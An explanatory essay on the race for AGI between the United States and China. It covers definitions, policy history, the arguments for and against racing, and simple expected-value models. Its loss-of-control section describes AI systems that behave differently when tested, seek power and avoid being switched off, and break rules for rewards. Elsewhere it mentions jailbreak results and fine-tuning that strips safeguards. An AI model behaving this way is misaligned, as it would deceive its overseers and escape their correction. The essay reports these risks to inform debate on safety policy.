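# The race for artificial general intelligence as a security concern: the United States, China, Russia and non-state actors

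## What the race for AGI is and who is in it

The race for artificial general intelligence (AGI) is the competition, mainly between American and Chinese companies and their governments, to build the first AI that can do most of the mental work people do. It became a security question because many officials and company heads believe the winner would gain power over everyone else, and fear that an authoritarian state could win. Some of them conclude that responsible developers should hurry, while their critics think hurrying is the larger danger.

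The American competitors are private companies. Google, Anthropic, Meta, OpenAI, xAI and the chip designer Nvidia signed a voluntary safety accord with President Donald Trump on 29 September 2026, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*. Nvidia mainly supplies chips, while the other five build advanced models. The Chinese companies include DeepSeek, which wants to be a "driving force" in developing AGI, and Zhipu, which plans to fund its own attempt from a stock market listing, according to Semafor's *Chinese AI firms scale aggressively to compete with US*. Other countries trail. *Europe and the Geopolitics of AGI* (Negele, Juijn and colleagues, 2025) puts European companies 6 to 12 months behind the leaders. Alex Karp, who runs the defence software company Palantir, has named Russia as an adversary alongside China, saying that either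 "we own AI or our adversaries China and Russia own AI". Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race* quotes this among many similar statements.

### The terms

*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (Rendall, Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung, 2026) defines AGI as AI that would perform most cognitive tasks at least as well as the most competent humans. Superintelligence is AI far more capable than humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. The paper suggests it may be as far ahead of people as people are of frogs.

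American official documents now use "super intelligence" to cover ordinary AI as well. On the day of the accord, Trump ordered federal agencies to write "Super Intelligence" in place of "Artificial Intelligence" where the law allows, and to propose a federal definition within 60 days, according to Business Standard's *US AI accord*. A US government statement about "super intelligence" may therefore not concern superintelligence.

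A frontier model is one of the most capable models at a given date, so the models that qualify change as the technology improves. Lawmakers want a threshold they can measure, and California's Senate Bill 53, which *Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) uses as an example, sets it at 10^26 computing operations in training. The processing power that developers need to train and run models is usually called compute. It depends on advanced chips, which is why chips matter so much in this rivalry.

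An open-weight model is one whose weights, the numbers that training produces, anyone can download and run. According to *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026), users can also modify such a model without restriction. Once people have downloaded copies, the developer has no practical way to recall them.

A decisive strategic advantage is a technological lead large enough to let its holder dominate all rivals. The philosopher Nick Bostrom raised the idea long before ChatGPT. Paul Triolo, in The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* (2025), points out that Bostrom was discussing whether AI development should be open or closed, and that people in Washington later applied the idea to great-power rivalry.

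### Whether there is a finish line

Whether the race for AGI has a clear finish line depends a good deal on how AGI is defined. OpenAI defines it as a highly autonomous system that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, which arguably includes physical labour. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) defines it as human-level performance on all or almost all cognitive tasks and excludes physical work. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis*, a RAND study by Sarma, Bhatt and colleagues (2026), lists eight definitions in use. One of them gives a score instead of a threshold. It measures systems against the abilities of a well-educated adult, and GPT-4 scored 27 per cent and GPT-5 scored 57 per cent.

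The expected date of AGI varies by decades depending on the definition. In a 2023 survey of AI experts, the median estimate was 2047 for machines that outperform humans at every task and 2116 for the full automation of labour. Some people think AGI already exists. *Pathways to AGI* (2026) mentions that Daniela Amodei, Anthropic's president, has speculated that current models have reached a kind of AGI, since the company's model Claude writes code about as well as the company's best engineers.

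Negele and colleagues sort the milestones into four groups, which they think AI might reach in roughly this order: automating AI research, then science more broadly, then cognitive work in general, then all work, including physical work. If that is right, experts could keep disagreeing about whether AGI has arrived until AI is broadly superhuman. Two governments could disagree in the same way. One might think it had won while the other thought several stages remained, or might panic over a milestone that its rival considered minor.

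Reaching even an agreed threshold would show only that an ability exists. Sarma and colleagues distinguish that moment from deployment, when people use the ability regularly, and from the point where it measurably changes economies or national security. American factories took two to four decades to turn electrification into sector-wide productivity gains. Sarma and colleagues note that AI may spread much faster because companies can distribute software almost instantly, but the first country to develop the ability could still benefit from it later than a rival.

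Policymakers in Washington disagree about how close AGI is and what winning the race would mean. Officials under President Joe Biden increasingly saw AGI as imminent and sought to slow China down by restricting its access to chips. Several of Trump's advisers doubted that AGI was close, and according to Transformer, their idea of victory changed accordingly. David Sacks, then the White House AI czar, said that winning meant the world running on American technology. That is a contest for market share, which lacks the finish line that a race to AGI requires. *Superpowers and AGI* (2026), from the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a Washington think tank, allows for the possibility that AGI will emerge gradually and nobody will be able to observe the moment it arrives. Officials would then have to decide how to act without knowing which phase of the race they were in.

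### How the race became a policy

American fear of losing to China predates the current generation of models, and it built up in steps.

- In 2017 China's State Council published its New Generation AI Development Plan, with the goal of making the country a world leader in AI by 2030. American technology and defence circles took notice at once.
- In 2021 the US National Security Commission on AI, under the former Google chief Eric Schmidt, warned that the country was unprepared for Chinese competition. It called for a fivefold rise in Pentagon spending on AI and for tighter controls on exports of chipmaking equipment.
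- In October 2022 the Biden administration imposed broad export controls, which are legal limits on selling advanced chips and the tools for making them to named countries, with China as the main target.
- In January 2025 DeepSeek released R1, a model that persuaded many observers that Chinese companies could build advanced AI despite the controls. Trump revoked Biden's executive order on AI the same day.
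- In July 2025 Trump's government published its AI Action Plan, which opens by declaring that the United States is in a race for global dominance in AI. The plan calls for removing regulatory barriers and building data centres faster.
- In 2026 the two governments turned towards talks. Trump and President Xi Jinping discussed AI in Beijing in May, and Rapley (2026), in *America and China are stuck in different AI races*, looked ahead to a White House meeting on AI security on 24 September.

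Calls for a slowdown grew in the same months. The Washington Examiner's *Tech insiders are building bunkers* carried an appeal for a treaty between Trump and Xi to end reckless competition. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, warned in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier* that AI could escape human control and that a Chinese lead would be gravely dangerous. Bauschard (2026), in *The Race to What?*, sees a contradiction in this position. Despite the talks, Trump still described AI as a race. Five days after the planned White House meeting, he said there would be a winner and a loser in super intelligence, adding, "probably not going to have a second place" (IANS, *Trump, tech giants sign ‘super intelligence’ accord*).

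### Building, copying and obtaining

Much of this debate is about AGI "in the wrong hands", a phrase that covers several fears. These fears need different remedies, so they should be considered separately.

The word "race" describes the fear that a rival state might build AGI first, with its own researchers and chips. Of the security fears about AGI, this is the only one that moving faster directly addresses.

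A rival state that could not build AGI in time might steal a model's weights or copy its abilities. One way to copy them is distillation, in which a developer trains one model on the outputs of another. Anthropic has accused Chinese companies of doing this to American models, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic says AGI could arrive by 2028*. The United States may be tempted too, since CNAS advises it to prepare to reverse engineer or steal AGI if China gets there first. Developing AI faster does little by itself to prevent copying, and a developer that speeds up without improving its security gives thieves a better model to take.

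Terrorist and criminal groups are very unlikely to train a frontier model, but they do not need to if they can download an open-weight one, misuse a commercial service or obtain stolen weights. Negele and colleagues note that targeted fine-tuning, a form of extra training, can bypass some of the safeguards in open-weight models. The risk from these groups depends much less on which country's laboratory builds a model first than on who can get access to it afterwards, and faster development could give them that access sooner.

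Triolo argues that American policy shifted from one of these fears to another. He says that in 2021 and 2022, the people who wanted to govern AI by governing compute worried about misuse in general, including by terrorists, and that the worry then narrowed to China as a state and the chip controls followed. He firmly opposes those controls and thinks the shift was a mistake. Even readers who disagree with him can accept that evidence for one fear is often used to support another. For example, a terrorist's use of a downloaded model is not evidence that China will build AGI first.

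### The race argument, step by step

The race argument is that a responsible developer should speed up because a worse actor would otherwise reach AGI first. Its defenders rarely state it in full, but it seems to need five premises, and each raises a different dispute.

1. AGI is near. Anthropic suggested in May 2026 that it could arrive as early as 2028. The dispute is about timing, and it overlaps with the one about definitions. Forecasters on the prediction platform Metaculus gave a median of about 2033 in early 2026, against about 2070 in 2020, though Sarma and colleagues warn that the platform's criteria set a lower bar than many definitions do. They find that surveys, forecasting platforms and models based on compute have all moved towards earlier dates.

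2. Being first matters greatly. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, wrote in *The Free World Must Prevail*, part of his 2024 series *Situational Awareness*, that superintelligence would give a military advantage comparable perhaps only with nuclear weapons. Here the dispute is over how ability becomes power. CNAS argues that a state would have to apply AGI to particular valuable tasks, at a tolerable cost, and that the conversion could sometimes fail. An opinion article, The Cipher Brief's *America’s AI Strategy Is Fighting the Last War*, goes further and denies that any single threshold confers a decisive advantage.

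3. A worse actor is trying to reach AGI and could succeed. This joins a claim about intentions to one about means, and people contest both. DeepSeek and Zhipu state the aim openly. Seán Ó hÉigeartaigh and Kristy Loke, writing in The Wire China in 2025, replied that the Chinese government did not appear to share it, and that the real race was between American companies. Whether China could succeed if it tried is largely a question about chips.

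4. Speeding up changes who wins. It might not, if the rival copies the leader's work or responds by speeding up too. Triolo calls the race a self-fulfilling prophecy for roughly the latter reason: each side hears that the other is racing and acts on it. Rendall and colleagues add that at most one party can win, with no guarantee that it would be the United States.

5. The added danger is worth it. Haste leaves less time for testing, and it raises the risk of losing control, meaning that humans could no longer direct or stop an advanced AI system. Rendall and colleagues think this risk alone makes any analysis that ignores it drastically incomplete. Aschenbrenner accepts that a tight race is dangerous and draws the opposite lesson, that democracies need a comfortable lead so that they have room for error. The two positions part over whether whoever is ahead would really spend the lead on safety.

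The first four premises are factual claims, and the argument needs all of them to be true. If each had an 80 per cent chance of being true and they were independent, the chance that all four were true would be about 41 per cent (0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8 × 0.8). The premises are not independent, so this figure is only an illustration. A low figure would not defeat the argument, because even a modest chance of permanent domination by a dictatorship might justify a great deal of effort to prevent it. But by the same reasoning, a modest chance of losing control of the AI might also justify a great deal of effort. The argument therefore depends on how the two dangers compare, and on how much racing would reduce the first and increase the second.

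## The case for reaching AGI before authoritarian states

Leopold Aschenbrenner and Dario Amodei, two of the best-known advocates of an American lead in AI, both expect the years around AGI's arrival to be dangerous whoever builds it first. But they think it would be worse for an authoritarian state to lead, because it could make its rule permanent, coerce other countries and take less care over safety.

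People who make this case nearly always have China in mind. In his January 2026 essay *The Adolescence of Technology*, Amodei ranks the actors he fears in order of severity. The Chinese Communist Party (CCP) comes first, because China is second only to the United States in AI and already runs a high-tech surveillance state. Democracies with advanced AI come next, followed by non-democratic countries with large data centres, and then AI companies.

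### Why a dictatorship might become permanent

Dictators depend on soldiers to fire on crowds and police to make arrests, and some of them refuse, desert or join a coup. Amodei thinks this has always limited how repressive a state can be, and that powerful AI would remove the limit. In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner imagines a robotic army and police force that obey one leader perfectly, so that neither a coup nor a popular revolt could succeed. Past dictatorships all ended eventually, but he thinks this kind might not.

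Amodei names four tools that worry him most:

- Fully autonomous weapons. A swarm of millions or billions of armed drones might defeat any army, and could also follow every citizen around.
- Surveillance. AI could read the world's electronic communications and list everyone who disagrees with the government, including people who never said so openly.
- Propaganda. A personal AI agent that knows someone for years could gradually shape all of that person's opinions.
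- Strategic advice. A "virtual Bismarck" could plan how to use the other three, along with diplomacy and economic policy.

He accepts that some of these have legitimate defensive uses, and cites the drones that have helped to defend Ukraine. But he is concerned that together they favour autocracies.

Weaker versions of some of these tools already exist. Anthropic's policy paper *2028* (2026) cites Xinjiang, where Chinese security agencies combine facial recognition, biometric data and monitoring of communications. China also exports such technology to other autocratic governments. This is good evidence that the CCP would use stronger tools if it had them. It is much weaker evidence that AI could make a regime permanent. The system in Xinjiang still needs a great many human officials, so that claim is an extrapolation to machines that nobody has built yet.

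Aschenbrenner writes that he supports democracy because he does not know what the right values are, and so wants a society that can experiment and correct its errors. This gives him a reason beyond a preference for American values to worry about a ruler who could never be removed, since that ruler's mistakes would also become permanent.

### Coercion abroad

Aschenbrenner illustrates military advantage mainly with the Gulf War of 1991. Iraq had the world's fourth-largest army and plenty of time to dig in. The American-led coalition had roughly the same numbers but was 20 to 30 years ahead in technology, and it won the ground war in 100 hours. *Situational Awareness* puts the coalition's losses at 292 people and 31 tanks, and Iraq's at 20,000 to 50,000 people and more than 3,000 tanks. Aschenbrenner expects superintelligence to compress decades of military research into a few years, so that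 a lead of one to three years could produce a similar mismatch.

Amodei uses an even more lopsided comparison in *Policy on the AI Exponential*, a June 2026 essay. He thinks a country three years behind in AI could be like an army of medieval swordsmen facing Marines from the Second World War. It is unclear whether such an advantage would last, and both men's comparisons assume that a country can turn AI into working weapons quickly.

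Aschenbrenner and Amodei both question whether nuclear weapons would still deter an attack. Aschenbrenner thinks better sensors and tiny drones could find and disable an enemy's nuclear forces. Amodei is less certain, but says deterrence might not hold and the stakes are too high to rely on it. He adds that one country might take over another through surveillance and propaganda, with no clear moment when a nuclear response would make sense.

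People also object that defences would improve along with the attacks. Amodei replies that only comparably powerful AI could provide those defences, so the objection amounts to hoping for a balance of power in AI. He doubts that such a balance would be stable, because each generation of AI can help build the next, and the leader might keep extending its lead.

Even a stable balance of power would not fully reassure him. The world could divide into blocs, as in George Orwell's *Nineteen Eighty-Four*, with each autocracy repressing its own people and none able to conquer the others. This possibility makes his case depend less on a decisive strategic advantage, but it also exposes a gap in his argument. If the United States reached AGI first and China followed two years later, the CCP could still use it to repress people at home. Being first would prevent that only if the United States used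 its advantage to stop or restrain China.

Anthropic gives more immediate examples. It says the Chinese military is already buying commercial AI, including DeepSeek models that coordinate swarms of unmanned vehicles. It also considers what would have happened if a Chinese laboratory had been first to build a model as capable as Claude Mythos Preview, which Anthropic gave to selected partners in April 2026. The model can find software vulnerabilities and chain them together without human help. The CCP would have had first access to that ability, and Anthropic thinks the party could have used it to get further into critical American infrastructure. This scenario requires neither AGI nor a permanent lead, so it is more plausible than world conquest, but it would also do less harm.

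### Weaker safety norms

The third fear is that the leader's safety practices will spread to everyone else. Anthropic reports that only 3 of 13 top Chinese AI laboratories had published any safety evaluation results as of 2025, and none had disclosed tests for chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear risks. When the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, a US government body, used a common jailbreak (a way of getting around a model's safeguards), DeepSeek's R1-0528 complied with 94 per cent of overtly malicious requests, compared with 8 per cent for the American models tested.

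The gap in the jailbreak test is large, but the test measures how easily people can misuse a model. It is weak evidence about which country would be more likely to lose control of a superhuman system, and neither has a proven method for keeping control of one. The count of published evaluations partly measures openness, since a laboratory can run tests without publishing them.

In CNAS's *Promethean Rivalry* (2025), Bill Drexel argues more broadly that the contest will shape norms on the conduct of war, the power of the state, human genetics, and catastrophic risks. He rates the likelihood of cooperation between the United States and China in each area, from "negligible" on state power to "medium-low" on catastrophic risks. From this he concludes that near-equality between the two countries would itself be hazardous, because neither could set standards and both would have a reason to lower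 them. He therefore wants the United States to seek "decisive technical superiority" and spend less effort on cooperation that he thinks China will refuse.

### What the advocates would do with a lead

In *Situational Awareness*, Aschenbrenner argues for a comfortable lead of about two years rather than two months. He expects an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems rapidly build better ones, and thinks a country only two months ahead would rush through it without any margin for safety. A country two years ahead could "cash in" some of its lead, perhaps by pausing for six months at a critical point or moving much of its compute to safety research.

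Once it was clear that the United States would win, he would offer China a deal. China would get a guarantee of noninterference and a share of the peaceful benefits in return for accepting limits on the spread of the technology. He compares this to the American offer of help with civilian nuclear power in exchange for nonproliferation.

He does not think a treaty could come first. During the Cold War, the superpowers could agree to cut their arsenals because each kept thousands of warheads and would have gained little by cheating. If a few months' lead in AGI could be decisive, a country might win the race by secretly breaking an agreement. His plan therefore puts the deal after the victory, but China would then have to trust a rival that no longer needed its consent.

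Amodei's first version of the plan puts more weight on allies. Amodei, in *Machines of Loving Grace*, published in October 2024, proposes an "entente" of democracies. It would work roughly as follows:

1. The members secure the supply chain for AI, build quickly, and block or delay their adversaries' access to chips and chipmaking equipment.
2. They use the resulting advantage, even if it is temporary, to achieve military superiority.
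3. They offer the benefits of powerful AI to more and more countries in exchange for support.
4. The remaining adversaries become isolated, until they are better off giving up the contest and taking the same bargain.

He hopes this might lead to an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when liberal democracy seemed to have won. His June 2026 essay keeps the coalition and adds conditions for joining it. Members would share chips, coordinate safety rules and help defend one another, and would have to reject AI-powered repression at home. Ideally, the whole world would join.

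Anthropic turned this reasoning into two scenarios for 2028. In one, the United States tightens its chip controls and curbs distillation. American models are 12 to 24 months ahead and the lead is growing, so China does not match the breakthroughs of 2028 until 2029 or 2030. Democracies have time to set the rules, and the United States has more leverage to bring China into safety talks.

In the other scenario, Washington leaves the loopholes open. Chinese models are only a few months behind, and China compensates by adopting them faster across its economy and armed forces. It sells cheap AI to much of the world. Companies in both countries feel pressure to release models without careful testing, and their governments hesitate to regulate for fear of falling behind.

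The scenarios illustrate a policy choice, and in them the outcome depends mostly on American policy. Anthropic competes with the Chinese companies it wants to restrict and would gain commercially from some of these measures, which is a reason to check its factual claims but does not make them false. Anthropic expects a continuing contest with no finish line, in which one side or the other is better placed to shape the rules.

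### Accelerating and slowing the rival

Someone who accepts all these fears could conclude that the United States should build AGI as fast as possible and remove whatever holds its companies back, or that it should hold a lead mainly by slowing China, above all by denying it chips. Either policy could widen the gap, but slowing China gives the United States more time, while accelerating leaves it less.

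President Trump has come close to arguing for outright acceleration. On 13 September 2026, a reporter asked him whether the industry should slow down or face regulation. The day before, Amodei had called for a slowdown so that safety measures could catch up, and Elon Musk and Sam Altman had agreed. Trump answered that the United States was ahead of China and should stay there "because whoever wins AI wins", according to *US Must Beat China In AI Race, Regulation Can Wait* (2026). AsiaOne's *Trump downplays the need to check AI development* (2026) reports that he also suggested winning would itself help address the risks. He accepted the need for some regulation but gave no specifics.

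At a summit of Asia-Pacific leaders that November, Trump opposed "any form of globalist regulation" of what he calls superintelligence, but said that people had to manage its "bad elements" carefully (*Trump Claims US Leads In 'Superintelligence', Xi Advocates 'AI For All'*, The Daily Jagran, 2026). A congressional commission had gone further in 2024, proposing a "Manhattan Project" to reach AGI.

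Other officials use similar language for a different policy. Quaggin (2026), in *US 'superhero', China 'supervillain' in global AI contest*, reports that Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said the "biggest risk" in AI was China getting ahead. Two days later, at an event about export controls, Representative Brian Mast described America as the superhero and China as the supervillain, and Senator Jim Banks spoke of a "moral race". Talk of a race therefore does not show which policy a politician supports.

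Amodei mainly argues for slowing the rival. In his January 2026 essay, he says that stopping AI or even slowing it substantially is untenable because authoritarian countries would carry on if democracies held back. But he argues that denying China chips and chipmaking equipment for a few years would create a "buffer" that democracies could use to build AI more carefully. He thinks controls can provide a few years at most, since China will eventually make its own chips. He still wants democracies to move fast enough to "comfortably beat" the autocracies, so his plan includes some acceleration. He later went further than the essay by calling for pacing, a deliberate slowdown at the frontier.

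His domestic proposals would also be hard to reconcile with outright acceleration. In the June 2026 essay, he calls for mandatory outside testing of the most powerful models and for a government power to block their release if the risks are unacceptable. Drexel's position is harder to classify. In CNAS's report, he wants America to expand its lead in compute, data, talent and institutions as aggressively as possible. He acknowledges that safety advocates fear such a race, but argues that it is already under way and that there is no better feasible alternative.

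The two conclusions can conflict. If winning means the world runs on American technology, selling chips to China might count as progress. Amodei compares such sales to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea and boasting that Boeing made the missile casings. Someone who shares his fear of the CCP therefore has a reason to support chip controls, but that fear alone is not a reason to drop safety tests in the United States.

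### A worked example

A simple calculation with invented numbers illustrates the disagreement. It assigns a value of 1 to control of AGI by one's own side, 0 to loss of control to the AI, and v to control by the rival. If one thinks a rival's victory would be bad but better than losing control to the AI, v lies between 0 and 1.

Suppose that racing gives one's own side a 90 per cent chance of winning and a 20 per cent risk of losing control of the AGI, while not racing gives a 50 per cent chance of winning and a 10 per cent risk. Suppose also that the risk is the same whoever wins. The score for each choice is then the chance of keeping control multiplied by the average value of the possible winners, weighted by their chances of winning.

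With v = 0.5:

- Racing: 0.8 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.5) = 0.8 × 0.95 = 0.76
- Not racing: 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.5) = 0.9 × 0.75 = 0.675

With v = 0.8:

- Racing: 0.8 × (0.9 × 1 + 0.1 × 0.8) = 0.8 × 0.98 = 0.784
- Not racing: 0.9 × (0.5 × 1 + 0.5 × 0.8) = 0.9 × 0.9 = 0.81

Racing is the better choice when v, the value assigned to a Chinese victory, is below about 0.73, so it is better at 0.5 but not at 0.8. Two people could therefore agree on every fact about China's progress and the risks of haste, and still disagree about racing because they differ over how bad a Chinese victory would be.

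Every other input is also open to dispute. If v stays at 0.5, not racing becomes the better choice when racing's risk of loss of control exceeds about 29 per cent. If China responds by speeding up too, leaving the chance of winning at 50 per cent, the score for racing falls to 0.60. Advocates of racing would object to the assumption that the risk is the same whoever wins, because they expect China to be less careful. Assuming a higher risk if China wins would lower the value of a Chinese victory and strengthen the case for racing.

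The example also shows why slowing the rival appeals to Amodei. If chip controls raised the chance of winning to 80 per cent and left the risk of loss of control at 10 per cent, the score would be 0.81 with v = 0.5 and about 0.86 with v = 0.8. Both scores are higher than those for racing or not racing at the same value of v. This assumes that the controls work and do not provoke China into a more reckless effort.

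### Whether a Chinese victory would be worse

Participants in this debate disagree about how much worse CCP rule would be than the alternatives, though few defend it. *How good would a CCP dominated AI future be*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, concedes that a future under the CCP might give most beings reasonable welfare, but argues that it would miss the far greater value that continued moral progress in a freer society could bring. The post attributes the problem more to the Party's system of government than to Chinese values.

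Under that argument, v depends on what one values. It might be quite high for someone who cares mainly about survival and ordinary living standards, but very low for someone who compares outcomes across a civilisation spread over the universe, as the post does, because a "pretty good" future could be worth a tiny fraction of an excellent one.

The Current Affairs essay *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticizes Amodei for viewing international relations as a story of good democracies against bad autocracies. It argues that authoritarian rule concerns how a state treats its own people and does not by itself make that state a threat to others. Amodei concedes that the Chinese people would probably suffer most from the CCP's use of AI, and the essay calls it strange to treat this as a reason to help the US government develop new weapons.

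Critics can fairly object that repression at home does not prove an intention to conquer abroad. Advocates reply that the danger comes from combining an autocratic government with overwhelming power. Aschenbrenner admits that he does not know the Chinese Communist Party's intentions, and says it might behave responsibly even with superintelligence. But he would rather not take that chance, given its treatment of Uyghurs and Hong Kong and its aims towards Taiwan.

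### Whether the winner could abuse its power

The argument about soldiers and police also applies to democracies. Forethought's *AI-Enabled Coups* warns that AI systems loyal to one person could replace the people any ruler depends on. A powerful head of state could push for military AI that puts their commands first, despite legal limits. A race might also increase this risk by leading armed forces to adopt such systems before adequate safeguards exist.

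Companies are a concern for similar reasons. *It's 2030 and we fucked up. How did it happen?* (2026), a blog post about how AI could go wrong, warns about measures that reduce competition between AI providers or restrict advanced AI to a chosen few, though it accepts that safety may require some restrictions. The Decoder's *Anthropic CEO warns democracies must protect themselves from their own AI* applies the concern to Anthropic. The company had a US defence contract worth up to $200 million and supplied its models through Palantir, whose other customers include the US immigration enforcement agency. Anthropic's attempt to protect democracy from foreign autocrats could therefore help strengthen autocracy in the United States.

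Amodei takes the objection seriously and compares AI-armed democracies to an immune system, which people need but which can attack the body. He argues that democracies should use AI for defence in every way except those that would make them more like their autocratic adversaries. He rules out domestic mass surveillance and mass propaganda entirely. For autonomous weapons, he wants enough "fingers on the button" that a handful of people could not operate a drone army alone.

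The June 2026 essay proposes policies based on some of these ideas. It would ban the domestic use of fully autonomous weapons and require those used elsewhere to respond to courts, legislatures or senior human overseers. It would also stop the government from buying Americans' personal data in bulk for surveillance. People facing government action would have a right to AI advice at least as capable as the government's own. Companies would need more internal checks, such as Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust, an independent body meant to hold the company to its mission.

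Democracies start with courts, elections and a free press, which these proposals can build on. But Amodei admits that AI needs so few people to operate it that a government could get around existing safeguards, some of which are already eroding. New safeguards would have to be in force before the lead became large, because a winner that no longer needed anyone's cooperation could break a promise to add them later.

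If the risk of abuse lowers the value of one's own side winning from 1 to 0.7, while v stays at 0.5, racing scores 0.544 and not racing scores 0.54. Racing then loses almost all of its advantage, even though the assumptions about China are the same.

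## The case against racing

The main critics of racing agree with its advocates that AGI may be near and could bring enormous power, but they argue that, if so, racing makes a country less safe. *Against racing to AGI* (Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum, 2025) argues from national self-interest, so its case does not require Americans to care what happens to anyone else. It defines racing as letting the goal of reaching AGI first drive most decisions about AI. A racing country avoids rules that would slow its own developers and tries to slow everyone else's. Amodei's position only half fits that definition, because he calls for pacing.

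### Why the prize makes the race dangerous

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) assume that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments know this and care above all about survival. They think any argument for racing needs both assumptions. They ask what a rival would do if both were true, without defending either.

China would see an American project as a threat to its existence, because the finished system might be able to disarm its nuclear forces. It would have to act before the system was finished. It might attack data centres or chip factories with cyber operations or conventional weapons, hoping that the war stayed limited. Katzke and Futerman consider three ways in which the United States could escape this danger, and find a problem with each:

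- China might not understand what superintelligence could do. But then it would not be racing, and the United States would have no reason to hurry.
- The United States might build the system in secret. But data centres, energy use, supply chains and the movements of researchers are hard to hide.
- China might not attack because it expected to win. But that requires a very close race, with no time to spare for safety.

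Theft could also remove China's motive to attack by letting China keep up. The United States therefore loses its lead if its security is poor, but gives China a reason to attack if its security is good.

The argument works best against people who expect an overwhelming victory. Aschenbrenner's comfortable two-year lead is the situation that would alarm China most. The argument is weaker against Anthropic's scenarios for 2028, in which the leader gains influence over the rules but the contest continues. Governments may also know less than the argument requires. Rendall and colleagues think leaders could dismiss superintelligence as science fiction, and they find it hard to imagine either country attacking a nuclear-armed rival over seemingly harmless research. But they point out that the United States risked nuclear war during the Cuban missile crisis, and they think an attack would become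 much more likely if an intelligence explosion were visibly under way.

A race could also lead to war without anyone planning a preventive attack. Rendall and colleagues describe several ways this might happen. Faster military AI would leave leaders less time to decide in a crisis, and a country that was falling behind might automate part of its nuclear command, as the Soviet Union did with its "dead hand" system. AI is also harder to count than missiles, so both sides might go to war believing they would win. A country might also be quicker to fire if it believed, even wrongly, that AI could find its submarines.

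If superintelligence did not bring a decisive advantage, much of Katzke and Futerman's argument would no longer hold, but neither would the main reason for racing. Mateusz, in a 2025 post for the research group Convergence Analysis, argues that the race could still leave both countries worse off. They might end up in a standoff like the Cold War, with better weapons, more hostility and no winner, and even the country that finished ahead could be in more danger than before the race.

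### Losing control

Critics of racing rely most on the danger of losing control of the AI system, which, unlike preventive war, is new to arms races. Katzke and Futerman observe that a system able to defeat a superpower's armed forces could also defeat those of the country that built it. Losing control would therefore be worse if the system were more militarily powerful.

Rendall and colleagues explain why a system might escape control even if nobody wanted it to:

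- Designers may specify a goal badly, and the system may pursue what they wrote and not what they meant.
- Training rewards good behaviour, but many different goals can produce the same behaviour. A system that behaved well in training could act differently in use.
- Frontier models can often tell when people are testing them, and sometimes adjust their behaviour.
- Almost any goal is easier to achieve with more power and resources, and harder to achieve after someone has switched the system off.

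None of this requires the system to be conscious or to hate people. Max Tegmark (2024), in *The Hopium Wars*, points out that someone fleeing a heat-seeking missile has no reason to care whether it is conscious.

Some evidence supports the early steps of this argument. Rendall and colleagues cite investigations of a 2026 hacking incident involving OpenAI and the model-sharing company Hugging Face as evidence that AI systems knowingly break rules in pursuit of rewards. The later steps, in which a superhuman system disempowers humanity, remain a forecast. In the 2023 survey of AI researchers, 40 per cent thought there was at least an even chance that power-seeking AI would emerge by 2043. This result indicates serious concern but does not measure the risk, and power-seeking AI might not succeed even if it emerged.

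The case against racing depends on how much haste adds to this risk. Katzke and Futerman think the argument for racing itself implies a high risk. To give one side a decisive win, a superintelligence would have to be far more capable than every other AI system, which suggests a very sudden jump in ability. Methods that controlled the previous system might then fail, and there would be little time to invent new ones.

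Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum add that much safety research is useful only if developers can stop. They borrow a simple account from the philosopher Joe Carlsmith, in which development is safe as long as a developer's ability to make its models safe stays ahead of their capabilities. Researchers test models partly to find out when that condition is about to fail. But a warning is of little use if the developer has to release the model anyway because a rival is close behind.

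Advocates of racing argue, reasonably, that slowing AI development would slow safety research too, because safety researchers need powerful models to study and may soon need them as assistants. Dung and Hellrigel-Holderbaum reply that if racing doubles the speed of development, researchers have only half as long to work with each generation of models before a more dangerous one replaces it. Less safety work gets done at every level of capability, even if better models make that work faster. A racing company could compensate by assigning twice as many AI researchers to safety, but it would have to take the computing power from developing more capable models.

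Solving alignment, the problem of making AI systems act as their developers intend, would not remove the other dangers that critics of racing list. People could misuse an obedient AGI, or fight a war to prevent a rival from getting one. A series of smaller disruptions might cause institutions to collapse. Companies and governments might also hand more and more decisions to AI because their competitors did, until people no longer had real control. Preventing these outcomes takes laws, negotiations and public debate, and AI can speed those up only so much.

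Tegmark goes further than the other critics and calls the contest a "suicide race", in which both sides lose as soon as either builds AGI, whereas the winner of an arms race ends up better off than the loser. This would be true if AGI arrived before anyone could control it, which he thinks highly likely. He bases that judgement on his knowledge of the field, in which his research group has worked since 2017, rather than on a calculated probability. Someone who puts the risk at 10 per cent would still consider racing a terrible gamble, but a frightened government might take it.

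### A model of the race

Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman (2013), in *Racing to the Precipice*, built a small mathematical model of how competitors trade safety for speed. It works as follows:

1. Each team has a capability c, which measures how good it is at building AI. Chance sets c somewhere between 0 and a maximum, μ.
2. Each team chooses a level of safety s, from 0 (no precautions) to 1 (complete safety).
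3. The team with the highest value of c − s builds the AI first, so precautions cost speed.
4. The winner's AI succeeds with probability s and causes a disaster with probability 1 − s.
5. A team values its own success at 1 and a disaster at 0. It values a rival's success at 1 − e, where e is its enmity towards the rival. If e is 0, it does not care who wins. If e is 1, a rival's success is as bad as a disaster.

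The earlier worked example used v for the value of a rival's victory, which is the same as 1 − e here.

Suppose there are two teams, each knows the other's capability, and the leader is ahead by Δ. If the leader chooses safety s, the follower can overtake only by cutting its own safety to just below s − Δ. Its expected payoff would then be about s − Δ, the chance that its AI succeeded. If it let the leader win, its expected payoff would be (1 − e) × s. The follower therefore has no reason to overtake as long as:

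s − Δ ≤ (1 − e) × s

This simplifies to s ≤ Δ/e. The leader wants s as high as possible, because s is its chance of success, but the follower will overtake if s exceeds Δ/e. The leader therefore chooses s = min(1, Δ/e), which is its lead divided by the enmity, capped at 1.

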